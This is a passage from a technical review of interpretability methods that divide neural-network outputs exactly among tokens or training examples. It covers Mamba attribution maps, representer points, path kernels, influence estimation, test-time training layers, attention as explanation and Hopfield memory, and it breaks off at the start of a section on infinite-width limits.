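To say how much each token contributed to a block's output, an analyst has to split the output into one part per token. The SiLU makes this difficult because it doesn't preserve sums. If two neighbouring tokens each add 1 to its input, it returns 1.76, but applying it to each token's part separately gives 0.73 each, or 1.46 in total. Wolf and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the sigmoid. Pitorro and Treviso apply the SiLU to each token's part and accept an error. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million weights, the error on their measure grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. When they retrained the model without this SiLU, the error was zero and translation quality was almost unchanged (83.3 against 83.4). Retraining is useful to someone designing a model, but it doesn't make the split exact for the model with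 the SiLU.

Despite the error, their maps did better than M alone on a task with a known answer. They trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should draw on its original. For Mamba-2, their best map had an average precision of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for M alone. The gap was smaller for the original Mamba (0.47 against 0.36). In a harder task, a Mamba-2 model had to find the number that belonged to one of several keys. Their maps showed that the model didn't consistently focus on the right key. The maps from M didn't reveal this and often pointed to misleading tokens.

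*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the output back through all the layers. The method starts with the score of the predicted class and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, and is designed to keep the total the same. In the state-space step it treats A, B and C as constants, so relevance flows through M as if M were fixed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method by measuring how much larger the area under the class-score curve was when the least relevant patches were removed first than when the most relevant were. On Vision Mamba, this difference was 4.72 for MambaLRP, compared with 2.68 and 2.43 for the attribution and rollout methods of Ali and colleagues. When MambaLRP no longer treated A, B and C as constants, the difference fell to 0.14.

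Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input scored −0.02, no better than a random ranking. The ordinary gradient predicts the effects of small changes better than freezing does, but masking a patch is a large change, and neither method is guaranteed to predict its effect. Freezing did better in experiments on these models, but the identity doesn't explain why.

The ranking of methods also depends on the task. Pitorro and Treviso compared maps of German-to-English translation with word pairs matched by people. For a Mamba model with 130 million weights, M had an error rate of 0.84 in its best layer, and their own map had 0.46. But among methods that combine all layers, MambaLRP had a lower error rate (0.50) than theirs (0.68).

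These maps are most useful for finding things to check. In one photograph, MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese that the other methods missed or showed only in part. If the classifier relies on the watermark, editing it out should change the score.

### Does a large entry mark an important token?

M gives the exact weight on each input to the mixing step, but the weights are a poor guide to importance, even in the small example. Without decay, the two tokens have weights of 2 and 3 and values of 3 and 2, so each contributes 6 even though the later token has the larger weight.

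Contributions can also mislead, because a token in Mamba affects the weights on other tokens. In the version with decay, the earlier token contributes 3 and the later one 6, for a total of 9. Removing the later token also removes the halving that came with it, so the output falls from 9 to 6, a drop of only 3 even though the token contributed 6. Any method that freezes M misses this effect. In deeper layers, the input at position j already contains information from other tokens, so a large entry identifies a position but not necessarily the word there. The long-running dispute over whether attention weights explain a transformer's predictions therefore applies to Mamba's maps as well.

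Kakati and Puhan try to give tokens credit for changing the weights. MambaLIFT takes the difference between a class score on an image and on a reference image, such as random noise, and divides it among the inputs, with separate shares for the state's content and for the quantities that control it. Dividing the change in a product between its factors requires a convention. If two factors rise from 1 and 1 to 3 and 2, their product rises by 5. The change in the first factor alone accounts for 2, the change in the second alone accounts for 1, and the remaining 2 arises only because both changed. MambaLIFT gives half of that remainder to each factor. Other splits would add up to the same total, so an exact total doesn't determine how much credit each factor should get.

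In Kakati and Puhan's tests, the sum of the shares matched the difference in score to within about one part in ten million. They also planted four faults in their code to test their checks. One fault, a wrong derivative, left the totals exact, and only a separate comparison with the gradient exposed it. They state that the shares do not predict the effect of intervening on one of the mechanisms.

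In the masking tests, MambaLIFT's ranking beat MambaLRP's on both versions of VMamba when Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the average colour, but it was not clearly better on either when they blurred the pixels.

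## Can a trained network's output be divided exactly among its training examples?

With kernel regression, an analyst can list the training examples behind any prediction. A neural network's weights contain no such list, but every training example helped to shape them. Three identities use this fact to divide a trained network's output exactly among the examples. Unlike the identities for ReLU networks and linear attention, these don't hold for arbitrary weights. They require either that training has converged, which an analyst can check, or records kept during training.

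### The last layer of a network that has settled

In most classifiers, the last layer multiplies a vector of features h(x), the activations of the layer before it, by a matrix W to get one score per class. Suppose that training minimises the average loss on n examples plus a penalty λ‖W‖², which discourages large weights. At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the examples and the penalty pull on W with equal force in opposite directions:

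(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ + 2λW = 0

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to its scores. Solving for W and multiplying by h(x) gives

Wh(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ (h(xᵢ)·h(x)), where αᵢ = −gᵢ/(2λn)

Yeh, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and used the terms of the sum to explain predictions. Each term is positive if its training example raises the score of a class and negative if the example lowers that score. The formula is a kernel regression whose kernel is the inner product of features. Computing it requires only one pass over the training set and no records of training.

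If the gradient isn't zero, the formula's scores differ from the true ones by the leftover gradient times h(x), divided by 2λ. With λ = 0.001, which Yeh and colleagues used in one test, the error is 500 times the leftover gradient times h(x). They therefore fine-tune the last layer until it is very close to a stationary point. For a network that somebody else has trained, they refit the last layer to reproduce the network's own outputs, with the penalty added. For a classifier, this makes gᵢ the difference between the refitted and the original probabilities, so αᵢ no longer measures how badly the model fits the label of example i.

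The refit took seven seconds for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions, an older method that estimates the effect of giving a training example more or less weight. The probabilities computed from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual ones. But most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation is weak evidence that the underlying scores match.

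Yeh and colleagues also looked at an animal classifier that mistook 12 of 181 test images of antelopes for deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. These four images contained antelopes but were labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. The wrong labels are a plausible cause of the errors, and an analyst could test this by correcting the labels and retraining.

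However, the formula treats the features as fixed. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that it depends only on the representation that reaches the final layer. If training on an example helped the earlier layers learn to recognise horns, the formula doesn't count that contribution.

### A linear layer as attention over its training history

In plain gradient descent, each training example changes a linear layer's matrix by eₜxₜᵀ, where xₜ is the input that reached the layer and eₜ is the error signal, minus the step size times the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If W₀ is the matrix before training, the trained layer computes

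Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ·x)

This is again linear attention, with training inputs as keys, error signals as values and the new input as the query. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces the idea to work on the perceptron in the 1960s and applies it to every linear layer of a modern network. The method works even if training has not converged, but it requires a stored copy of everything that passed through the layer during training, so it cannot be used on a model trained without such records.

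Irie and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 3,000 steps with 128 images each. This produces 384,000 keys per layer, which take roughly 920 million numbers to store, while the network itself has about 1.3 million weights. They added up the attention weights for each digit. When the network classified a test image correctly, the correct digit had the largest total for 75% of images in the first layer and 85% in the last. When the network was wrong, the digit with the largest total in the last layer matched the network's answer 60% of the time.

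These totals use only the weights from the identity and leave out the error signals. A training image with a large weight contributes almost nothing if the network already had it right, because its error signal is then close to zero. Irie and colleagues also tried multiplying the weights by the size of the error signals, but saw no consistent pattern, perhaps because the size ignores the signs. For one correctly classified 6, some images of 0 had weights as high as those of the best-matching 6s.

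The identity is more informative about forgetting. When Irie and colleagues trained the network on MNIST digits and then on pictures of clothing, its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. Yet all the digit terms are still in the sum. Leaving out the clothing terms in every layer would restore the earlier matrices exactly, and so the earlier accuracy. In one case the network mistook a 1 for a 3, and the last layer's attention was mostly on dresses, which had the same output label as the digit 3.

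### One training step, exactly

The dual form divides the output of one layer at a time among the training examples. A whole network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, so dividing it exactly requires tracking how the output changes during training.

Suppose a network has a single weight, f(x) = w²x, and training starts at w = 1. The only training example is x = 1 with target y = 0, the loss is ½(f − y)², and the step size is 0.1. The loss gradient is (f − y) × 2wx = 2, so one step lowers w to 0.8. The output at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0.64, a change of −0.36. A first-order estimate multiplies the output's starting gradient, 2, by the weight change, −0.2, and gives −0.40. The estimate is off because the output's gradient, 2w, falls from 2 to 1.6 during the step. Using its average over the step, 1.8, gives the exact change, 1.8 × (−0.2) = −0.36.

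By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the same works for any network whose output varies smoothly with its weights. For a step from θₛ to θₛ₊₁,

f(x; θₛ₊₁) − f(x; θₛ) = Ḡₛ(x)·(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)

where Ḡₛ(x) is the integral of ∇f(x; θ) along the straight line between the two settings, as the position on the line goes from 0 to 1. In gradient descent, the update is a sum over training examples:

θₛ₊₁ − θₛ = −η Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ; θₛ)

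Example i contributes −η ℓᵢ′ Ḡₛ(x)·∇f(xᵢ; θₛ) to the change, where ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of its loss with respect to the output. Adding these contributions over all examples and steps gives the final output minus the output before training.

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) proved a version for infinitely small steps, in which the tangent kernel accumulates along the path of the weights into a "path kernel". *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) derived the exact version for steps of ordinary size and tested it on a small MNIST image classifier whose weights had been saved at every training step. The exact version closely reproduced the network's predictions when the gradient was evaluated at 200 points along each step, but using only one point, as in the first-order estimate,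 did not.

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the identity to AdamW, a widely used optimiser that adds momentum and weight decay to gradient descent. Weight decay shrinks the weights regardless of the data, so it gets a separate term that isn't assigned to any example. In a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, that term outweighed the examples' contributions in the last phase of training. AdamW also divides each weight's update by a running measure of its past gradients, which depends on all the examples. *ExPLAIND* takes this divisor as given, so it doesn't credit an example for changing the effect of the others through the divisor.

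With 100 points per step, their sums reproduced every classification by the transformer and by two image classifiers. With 10 points, they reproduced only 75% of the transformer's classifications. The calculation took about 20 hours on an H200 graphics processor, while all the training took less than five hours on part of an older processor.

Applying this directly to a large language model requires a record of its training steps. Eichin and colleagues simulated one training step from each of 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, using a batch of text similar to the original data. They then divided the resulting change in loss on other text among the model's weights. The parts added up to the true change with an error of less than 0.01%. This accounts accurately for the simulated steps, but it doesn't divide any of EuroLLM's outputs among its training documents.

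Even with complete records, the shares depend on a convention, as they did when MambaLIFT divided the change in a product between its factors. Here the convention is to follow a straight line between two settings of the weights. Bell and colleagues note that changing the weights one at a time is equally valid and gives the same outputs, but it can give the examples different shares. The difference shrinks as the steps get smaller.

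### What would have happened without the example?

An example's contribution describes a training run that took place. People who ask which examples are responsible for an output often want to know each example's counterfactual influence instead, which is how the output would change if that example were removed and the model retrained. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that measuring this for each of n examples takes n + 1 training runs.

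In the small network, an example's contribution can be very different from the effect of removing it. Suppose the network takes a second step, on an identical copy of its example. The weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.70 and the output from 0.64 to 0.49, so the first copy contributed −0.36 and the second −0.15. If we leave out either copy, the network takes only one step and ends at 0.64, so removing either one raises the final output by 0.15. The first copy's contribution is more than twice the second's, even though the two are interchangeable. Without the first copy, the second would have started from a larger error and lowered the output by more.

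*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) derives the part that a sum of contributions leaves out. Removing an example at one step changes the weights at which training computes every later gradient. Even to first order, the removal's effect on the final weights therefore includes a second sum, which accounts for the resulting changes in those gradients. TracIn, which scores training examples by adding up gradient inner products at saved checkpoints, also omits this second sum.

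Including the second sum doesn't make long retraining predictable. Schioppa and colleagues continued training the language model BERT and an image classifier from a checkpoint, giving one example slightly less weight and keeping the batches in the same order. They compared the changes in test loss with influence scores computed at the checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then dropped to around zero. For the image classifier, it started lower and also declined. In a related experiment, the weights of the altered and unaltered runs diverged exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, so a first-order estimate soon failed.

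An analyst also needs to specify the counterfactual question. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) considers removing an example from one particular run while keeping the same starting weights and sequence of batches. The effect can depend on when the run used the example. Someone deciding whether to collect more data of some kind would usually care about the average effect over many runs.

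Eichin and colleagues tested whether their path contributions predict how removing training data affects two image classifiers. The contributions did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, an approximate attribution method, but none of the methods did well. The researchers state that their scores are not causal. An exact division can still suggest which examples to remove in a retraining experiment, but its exactness is not evidence that the experiment will succeed.

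### Are trained networks kernel machines?

Domingos goes further and concludes from the path kernel that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, which memorise the training data and match new inputs against it. If so, the weights are a "superposition" of training examples, and there is reason to doubt that deep learning discovers new representations.

The trained weights are their starting values plus a sum of terms from the examples, but an analyst can't recover the individual terms from the total. The comparison with kernel machines is also looser than the title suggests. An ordinary kernel machine predicts Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, with the same aᵢ and b for every input. Domingos acknowledges that in the path-kernel formula aᵢ and b depend on x. Almost any function can be written that way, because one can choose the coefficients separately for each input to produce the required output.

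Bell and colleagues remove this dependence for classifiers. They set the last layer to zero before training, so that b is the same for all inputs, and they treat the logarithms of the class probabilities as the network's output. The derivative of the usual loss is then −1 for the correct class throughout training, which makes the coefficients constant. The training error now affects the kernel instead, because the gradient of the correct class's log-probability shrinks as the network becomes sure of that class. A large kernel value may therefore mean that the network kept getting a training example wrong, not that the two inputs are alike. Bell and colleagues found that kernel values did not track the distance between inputs, and that some points near class boundaries had extra weight.

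The kernel also depends on the path the weights took during training, so nobody can write it down in advance. By contrast, *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) observes that people usually choose a kernel by hand before training, and that a Gaussian kernel is easy to interpret because the closest examples determine the answer. In the first step of the small network, the kernel value of the example with itself is 1.8 × 2 = 3.6. If its label had been y = 1, the error would have been zero, the weight would have stayed at 1, and the value would have been 2 × 2 = 4. So changing a label changes how similar the inputs are under the kernel.

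This dependence undercuts the argument against learned representations. If a network develops new features during training, its gradients change, and the path kernel includes those changes. The formula holds whether the tangent kernel stays fixed or changes completely, so only a measurement can show which happened. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) reconstructed a small network's outputs from ten directions of weight change. The reconstruction was nearly exact for the first 20,000 epochs when it used gradients taken along the training path, and poor when it used only the gradients at initialisation.

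## If the computation is the same, does the classical interpretation carry over?

Suppose someone measures a table ten times and takes the average. This is a good estimate of the table's length if the errors are independent and don't favour one direction. If the tape measure has stretched, the average misses the true length no matter how many measurements go into it. The formula is the same in both cases, but the assumptions that justify treating the average as an estimate of the table's length hold only in the first.

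The classical methods in equivalence theorems also depend on hypotheses, which may concern the data, the objective or the parameters. In kernel regression, a large weight identifies a relevant past case only if each recorded answer is paired with the correct input. Gradient descent counts as learning if its loss measures something the system needs to get right, and an associative memory can return a stored item only if the items are far enough apart. A theorem that equates a network with one of these methods supplies the formula, but an analyst has to check whether the hypotheses hold in the trained model.

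### Function, algorithm and purpose

Cognitive scientists met a similar problem when they began to compare computer programs with minds. In *Representing Visual Information*, Marr separates the computational theory of a process, which covers what it computes and why, from the algorithm, which covers how. Marr's 1982 book *Vision* also treats physical implementation as a separate level. One of its examples is an operation that blurs an image and takes second derivatives, which helps to locate edges. Marr compares the formula with a piece of retina that roughly carries it out and a silicon chip built to do so. The retina and the chip function similarly but have almost nothing in common physically.

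Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two mechanisms "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires them to go through the same states by the same rules. Suppose two theories correctly predict how long people take to respond in an experiment. One calculates the time from an equation, and the other from the number of operations performed. Pylyshyn expects psychologists to prefer the second, because it derives the time from the process that produces the response.

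An exact identity guarantees only weak equivalence, which means that two systems compute the same function but may use different algorithms. Linear attention and its recurrent form are an example. Determining which steps a system takes requires evidence about its intermediate states. In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), Pylyshyn notes that finding an intermediate state shows that an operation consists of smaller steps, but failing to find one doesn't show that the operation is a single step.

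*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects that psychologists have no good grounds for choosing between models of the mind unless the models' states correspond to brain states. People who study neural networks are better off, since they can read every activation and know every basic operation. But this access mostly helps explain how a network computes something, and it doesn't settle what Marr calls the why.

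Equations describe how planets move, but as Pylyshyn points out, nobody thinks that planets consult a representation of those equations. Similarly, a layer's weights can change exactly as gradient descent on some loss would change them, even if reducing that loss is not what makes the layer useful.

Why a computation works can also depend on the data. Any number of three-dimensional scenes could produce the same flat image, yet people usually see the right one. Pylyshyn, following Marr, explains that the visual system behaves as though it assumed, for instance, that light usually comes from above. When light comes from below, the same computation can make a dent look like a bump.

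Changing a mechanism's inputs can show which patterns in its output come from the mechanism and which come from the inputs. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, imagines a sealed box that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. The box is transmitting English in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The regularity would disappear if the box transmitted German with the same wiring. A model that fitted months of the box's English output could therefore be completely wrong about how the box works.

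### Layers that take gradient steps as they read

Test-time training layers are a recent example of layers designed with an interpretation in mind. Each layer contains a small network f whose weights change as the model processes its input. For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does. It then updates f's weights with a gradient step on a loss between f(k) and v, such as ‖f(k) − v‖², and outputs f(q) using the new weights.

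Designers usually describe this as memory, in which the gradient steps store v under k and the query retrieves it. That description encouraged them to add better optimisers and deeper inner networks to make storage more faithful. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments that don't fit it. The experiments used two designs, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT was part of a language model with 760 million weights and of a model that draws a scene from a new viewpoint, and ViTTT was part of an image classifier.

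Liu and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps per token in two trained LaCT models. The inner loss fell, as expected if the layer was storing the pairs better, but both models got worse at their tasks. In other experiments, they changed the layer more drastically. They retrained models from scratch with gradient ascent, which raises the inner loss. Another version applied f to the key instead of the query. The table also includes two simplified versions they trained later. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the image score is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels.

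| Version | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New viewpoint: image score (higher is better) | Classification: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |
| Only last inner layer updated | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

Reversing the gradient and removing the query each made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the layers don't work by memorising keys and values at all, but the experiments better support a narrower conclusion.

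The damage from extra steps is weak evidence against interpreting the layer as a memory. The rest of each model was trained with a particular number of steps, so changing that number could hurt performance whether or not the layer acts as a memory. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this mismatch. The inner loss is also a poor measure of recall, because LaCT and ViTTT use −f(k)·v instead of the squared error. If v is 1, an output of 3 gives a lower loss (−3) than an output of 1 (−1), even though only the output of 1 matches v.

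Algebra almost entirely explains why gradient ascent works. With the loss −f(k)·v, reversing the gradient has the same effect as replacing v with −v. The model computes v with a learned matrix, so retraining can flip that matrix's sign and recover the original layer exactly. Liu and colleagues give essentially this explanation. A retrained ascent model may therefore be a memory whose contents have the opposite sign. Ascent on the squared error would be a harder test, because the further f(k) was from v, the further each step would push it away.

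Replacing the query with the key even improved the language model slightly, which would be very surprising without retraining. Liu and colleagues say they retrained the ascent models but don't say so for this change. If they did retrain, the result shows that a model can learn to do without separate queries, not that the original model ignored its queries. They expected the same change to severely impair ordinary attention, because each token would mostly attend to itself. But Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, found that attention trained with a symmetric score, which stays the same when two tokens are exchanged, did about as well as the usual kind on translation and text prediction.

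Liu and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of a LaCT model and found that they occupy different regions, so f receives queries unlike the keys it was fitted to. This would be a serious problem for a memory built from a complicated nonlinear f, but not necessarily for one built from a linear f. For example, if the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the queries are (5, 0) and (0, 5), the two groups don't overlap, but a linear f still returns the right value for each query, multiplied by five.

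The results show that the loss in the layer's definition is a poor indicator of what the layer does for the model, so an analyst shouldn't use it to judge how well the layer works. But the changing weights still act as a kind of memory, because they carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An analyst could test the original interpretation directly by feeding an earlier key back into f and measuring how close the output is to the value that came with that key.

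### Are these layers linear attention?

Liu and colleagues propose a different description, based on a theorem about any inner network whose last layer is linear and has no bias. Write f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for all the layers before the last. A gradient step on token i adds gᵢφᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ to W, where gᵢ is the error signal at f's output and φᵢ is φ with the weights it had when token i arrived. After token t, the layer's output is

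Wφₜ₊₁(qₜ) = W₀φₜ₊₁(qₜ) + Σᵢ gᵢ (φᵢ(kᵢ)·φₜ₊₁(qₜ))

The sum has the form of linear attention, with φᵢ(kᵢ) as keys, gᵢ as values and φₜ₊₁(qₜ) as the query. This is the same algebra as the dual form Irie and colleagues used, but the training history is now the text the model has read so far. A further theorem shows that momentum changes only the values, because each gᵢ then counts several times with decreasing weight.

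The equation is correct, but the term "linear attention" suggests more than the equation establishes. In ordinary linear attention, a token's query, key and value depend only on the vector at that token's position. Here the query φₜ₊₁(qₜ) depends on every earlier token, because the gradient steps also change φ.

A small inner network shows why this matters. Let f(x) = w·a·x, where w starts at 0 and a at 1, and let the layer take steps of size 1 on the loss −f(k)v. The model reads two tokens, each with k = 1 and v = 1. The first step changes w to 1 and leaves a at 1, and the second changes both to 2. For a query of 1, the output is 4, and the formula assigns 2 to each token. But if the model reads only one of the tokens, the output is 1, so removing a token lowers the output by 3 rather than 2. If a were fixed at 1, each token would contribute 1, and removing one would lower the output by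 1.

The limit on how many values linear attention can keep apart doesn't carry over either, because it comes from the size of W, and these layers can also store information in the weights of φ. The theorem applies to any network with a linear last layer that learns by gradient descent one example at a time. If meeting those conditions were enough to make a network linear attention, many ordinary networks would count as linear attention over their training data.

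For LaCT, even the equation is in doubt. LaCT orthogonalises each update, replacing the update matrix with a nearby one that has the same strength in every direction. For a single number, this keeps only the sign, so orthogonalising 3 and −1 separately and adding the results gives 0, whereas orthogonalising their sum gives 1. With momentum, LaCT orthogonalises a running sum of contributions from many tokens, but the rewritten formula orthogonalises each contribution separately. In a series of simplifications, removing orthogonalisation changed the language model's perplexity more than any other step, raising it from 15.97 to 16.80.

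The experiments support the new label better than the theorem does. When Liu and colleagues updated only the last inner layer, φ stayed fixed, so the query no longer depended on earlier tokens. This version beat the original on all three tasks. After they also removed a step that normalises the weights, the layer could process tokens in parallel, so it ran up to four times as fast and shortened training of the whole model by a factor of 1.19. These results show that a layer close to linear attention can replace the original with little or no loss in performance, but not that the original works the same way inside.

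### Attention weights as kernel weights

Softmax attention has two classical descriptions, which give the same weights different meanings. Tsai and colleagues treat it as kernel smoothing with the kernel exp(q·k/√d). This description holds for keys of any norm, unlike the match with a Gaussian kernel.

The identity holds so generally because Tsai and colleagues require only that a kernel be non-negative. Under the strict definition, as they note, a kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which makes it behave like an inner product of descriptions of the two items. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn kernels with neither property. For example, the word "it" may draw heavily on "dog" while "dog" draws nothing from "it", which is hard to describe as similarity. The identity does guarantee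 that the output is an average, so each of its entries lies between the smallest and largest corresponding entries of the values.

The weights in that average are exact, and many researchers have used them to show which words a prediction depends on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on text classifiers and question-answering models. Most of these models run a bidirectional recurrent network over the text, then average its states with attention weights. Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and compared the ranking with one based on gradients and another based on how much the output changes when a word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

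For film reviews, the attention ranking of words had an average agreement of 0.37 with the ranking from gradients and about 0.3 with the ranking from leaving words out. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both figures were around 0.1. The gradient and leave-out rankings agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately. Attention's agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks, and on one question-answering task it rose from 0.17 to 0.84.

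This contrast points to the assumption that fails, which is that each value belongs to a single case. In classical kernel regression, the answer yᵢ belongs to the case xᵢ. In the simple models, the vector at a position likewise comes from one word, so a weight on the position is a weight on the word. A recurrent network mixes words before attention is applied, so the vector at "waste" may contain information about the whole review. The deeper layers of transformers and Mamba have the same problem.

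Jain and Wallace also searched for very different attention weights that produce the same output. In one negative review, the trained model put most weight on "waste". A set of weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They argue that if both sets of weights produce the same output, neither explains it.

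If two positions both have the value 0.9, their weighted average is 0.9 whatever the weights. So if the values were nearly identical, changing the weights would barely change the output, even though the weights correctly describe how the layer combined the values. An analyst can check for this by measuring how much the values differ.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They propose comparing the model with one that weights all words equally. If equal weights work just as well, the task doesn't require attention, and being able to find alternative weights easily is little evidence about models that do need it. They also measure how much attention varies between training runs with different random seeds, and train whole models to make similar predictions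 with different attention. In another test, they use frozen attention weights to guide a simpler model. The alternative weights did poorly in this test, which suggests that the trained weights had captured something about the task that the alternatives had not.

The two papers partly answer different questions. Jain and Wallace show that attention weights are an unreliable guide to the effect of changing a word or a weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the trained weights can still contain useful information. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ask whether the weights help people decide when to trust a model. They considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, but their experiments with human participants still led them to reject attention as an explanation. So good agreement with gradients wouldn't be enough to justify showing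 the weights to users.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, expects the dispute to continue for some time. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises great caution but says attention weights can help diagnose a model when someone already knows which parts of the input should matter. If the model puts its weight on other parts, it is worth investigating further.

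### Attention as a memory

A Hopfield network, introduced in 1982, is a memory that stores patterns and recovers them from partial or noisy versions. It assigns an energy to every possible state and repeatedly updates the state until the energy settles, ideally at a stored pattern. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for patterns x₁, …, x_N with continuous entries. Up to a constant, the energy of a state ξ is

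E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½‖ξ‖²

and the update replaces ξ with Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·ξ) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·ξ). With β = 1/√d, keys as patterns and a query as the state, the pᵢ are exactly the weights of softmax attention.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates always bring the energy to a stationary level, whatever the patterns are. Their guarantee for retrieving a particular pattern xᵢ also depends on its separation, defined as xᵢ·xᵢ minus the largest inner product of xᵢ with another pattern. Their bound on the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as β times the separation grows, but it is useless when the separation is small.

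Suppose an attention layer has 64 keys with 64 entries each, all at right angles to one another, and a query identical to one of them. If the keys and the query have length 1, the layer averages almost evenly, as in the earlier example, and the matching key gets only 1.8% of the weight. If they have length 8, the matching key gets about 98%. The layer carries out the same Hopfield update in both cases, but it retrieves the matching key only in the second.

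The theorem on storage capacity needs similar care. It shows that the number of random patterns the memory can hold grows exponentially with d. But in the two examples Ramsauer and colleagues work out, with a failure probability of one in a thousand, it guarantees only about 7 patterns for d = 20 and 11 for d = 75. These are lower bounds, so the true capacity may be much larger. Both examples assume β = 1, whereas a standard attention head with d = 64 has β = 1/8. A trained model's keys also come from related words in the same text, so they are unlikely to be spread out like random patterns.

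When patterns are not well separated, the update can settle near an average of several patterns. If no pattern stands out, it ends near the average of them all. If a group of similar patterns is well separated from the rest, it can end near that group's average, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state.

To see which case applies to real models, they examined the attention heads of pretrained BERT models. For each head, they counted how many of the largest weights were needed to add up to 0.9, and took the median over many texts. They then sorted the heads into four classes by comparing this median with the number of tokens, N. The last column of the table gives the limits for a text of 512 tokens.

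| Share of tokens needed for 90% of the weight | Where such heads are common | Tokens out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| More than N/2 | Lower layers | More than 256 |
| N/8 to N/2 | Middle layers | 65 to 256 |
| N/32 to N/8 | Last layers | 17 to 64 |
| At most N/32 | Middle layers | At most 16 |

Most heads therefore average over groups of tokens, and many in the lower layers average over more than half the text. Only heads in the last class could be retrieving a single stored item, and even these may be averaging over a dozen tokens. A kernel smoother averages by design, so these measurements fit the smoothing description well, though they count against retrieval.

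The count is useful in its own right because an analyst can compute it for any head from the attention weights alone. Calling the result a metastable state is a stronger claim, because that term describes where repeated updates would end, and a transformer layer performs only one. A head may spread its weight widely because its query lies between several groups of keys, in which case further updates might move the state to one of those groups. An analyst can check this by repeating the update with the same keys.

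The output of a transformer layer also differs from the updated Hopfield state. The Hopfield version computes the values from the stored patterns, whereas a transformer computes them from the tokens with a separate matrix. Even a head that puts all its weight on one token's key returns that token's value, which may be very different from the key.

A designer can sometimes make the classical hypotheses true by construction rather than relying on training to do so. Ramsauer and colleagues describe a layer that stores the training set itself, with keys computed from the inputs and values from their labels. Each weight then belongs to a known example, and the output is a weighted average of known answers, as in kernel regression. They also allow training to adjust the stored patterns. The formula stays the same, but the patterns move away from the examples, so a large weight may no longer correspond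 to a training example an analyst could look up.

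## How close is a finite network to its infinite-width limit?

ReLU networks, linear attention and softmax attention match classical formulas at any width, but neural networks match kernel regression with a fixed tangent kernel exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. An analyst who wants to use kernel tools on a real network therefore needs to know how far that network is from the infinite-width limit. Mathematicians have proved many error bounds, but most describe an average over random starting weights or contain constants that nobody has calculated.

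### Before training: a random function

Take a network with one hidden layer of width n,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

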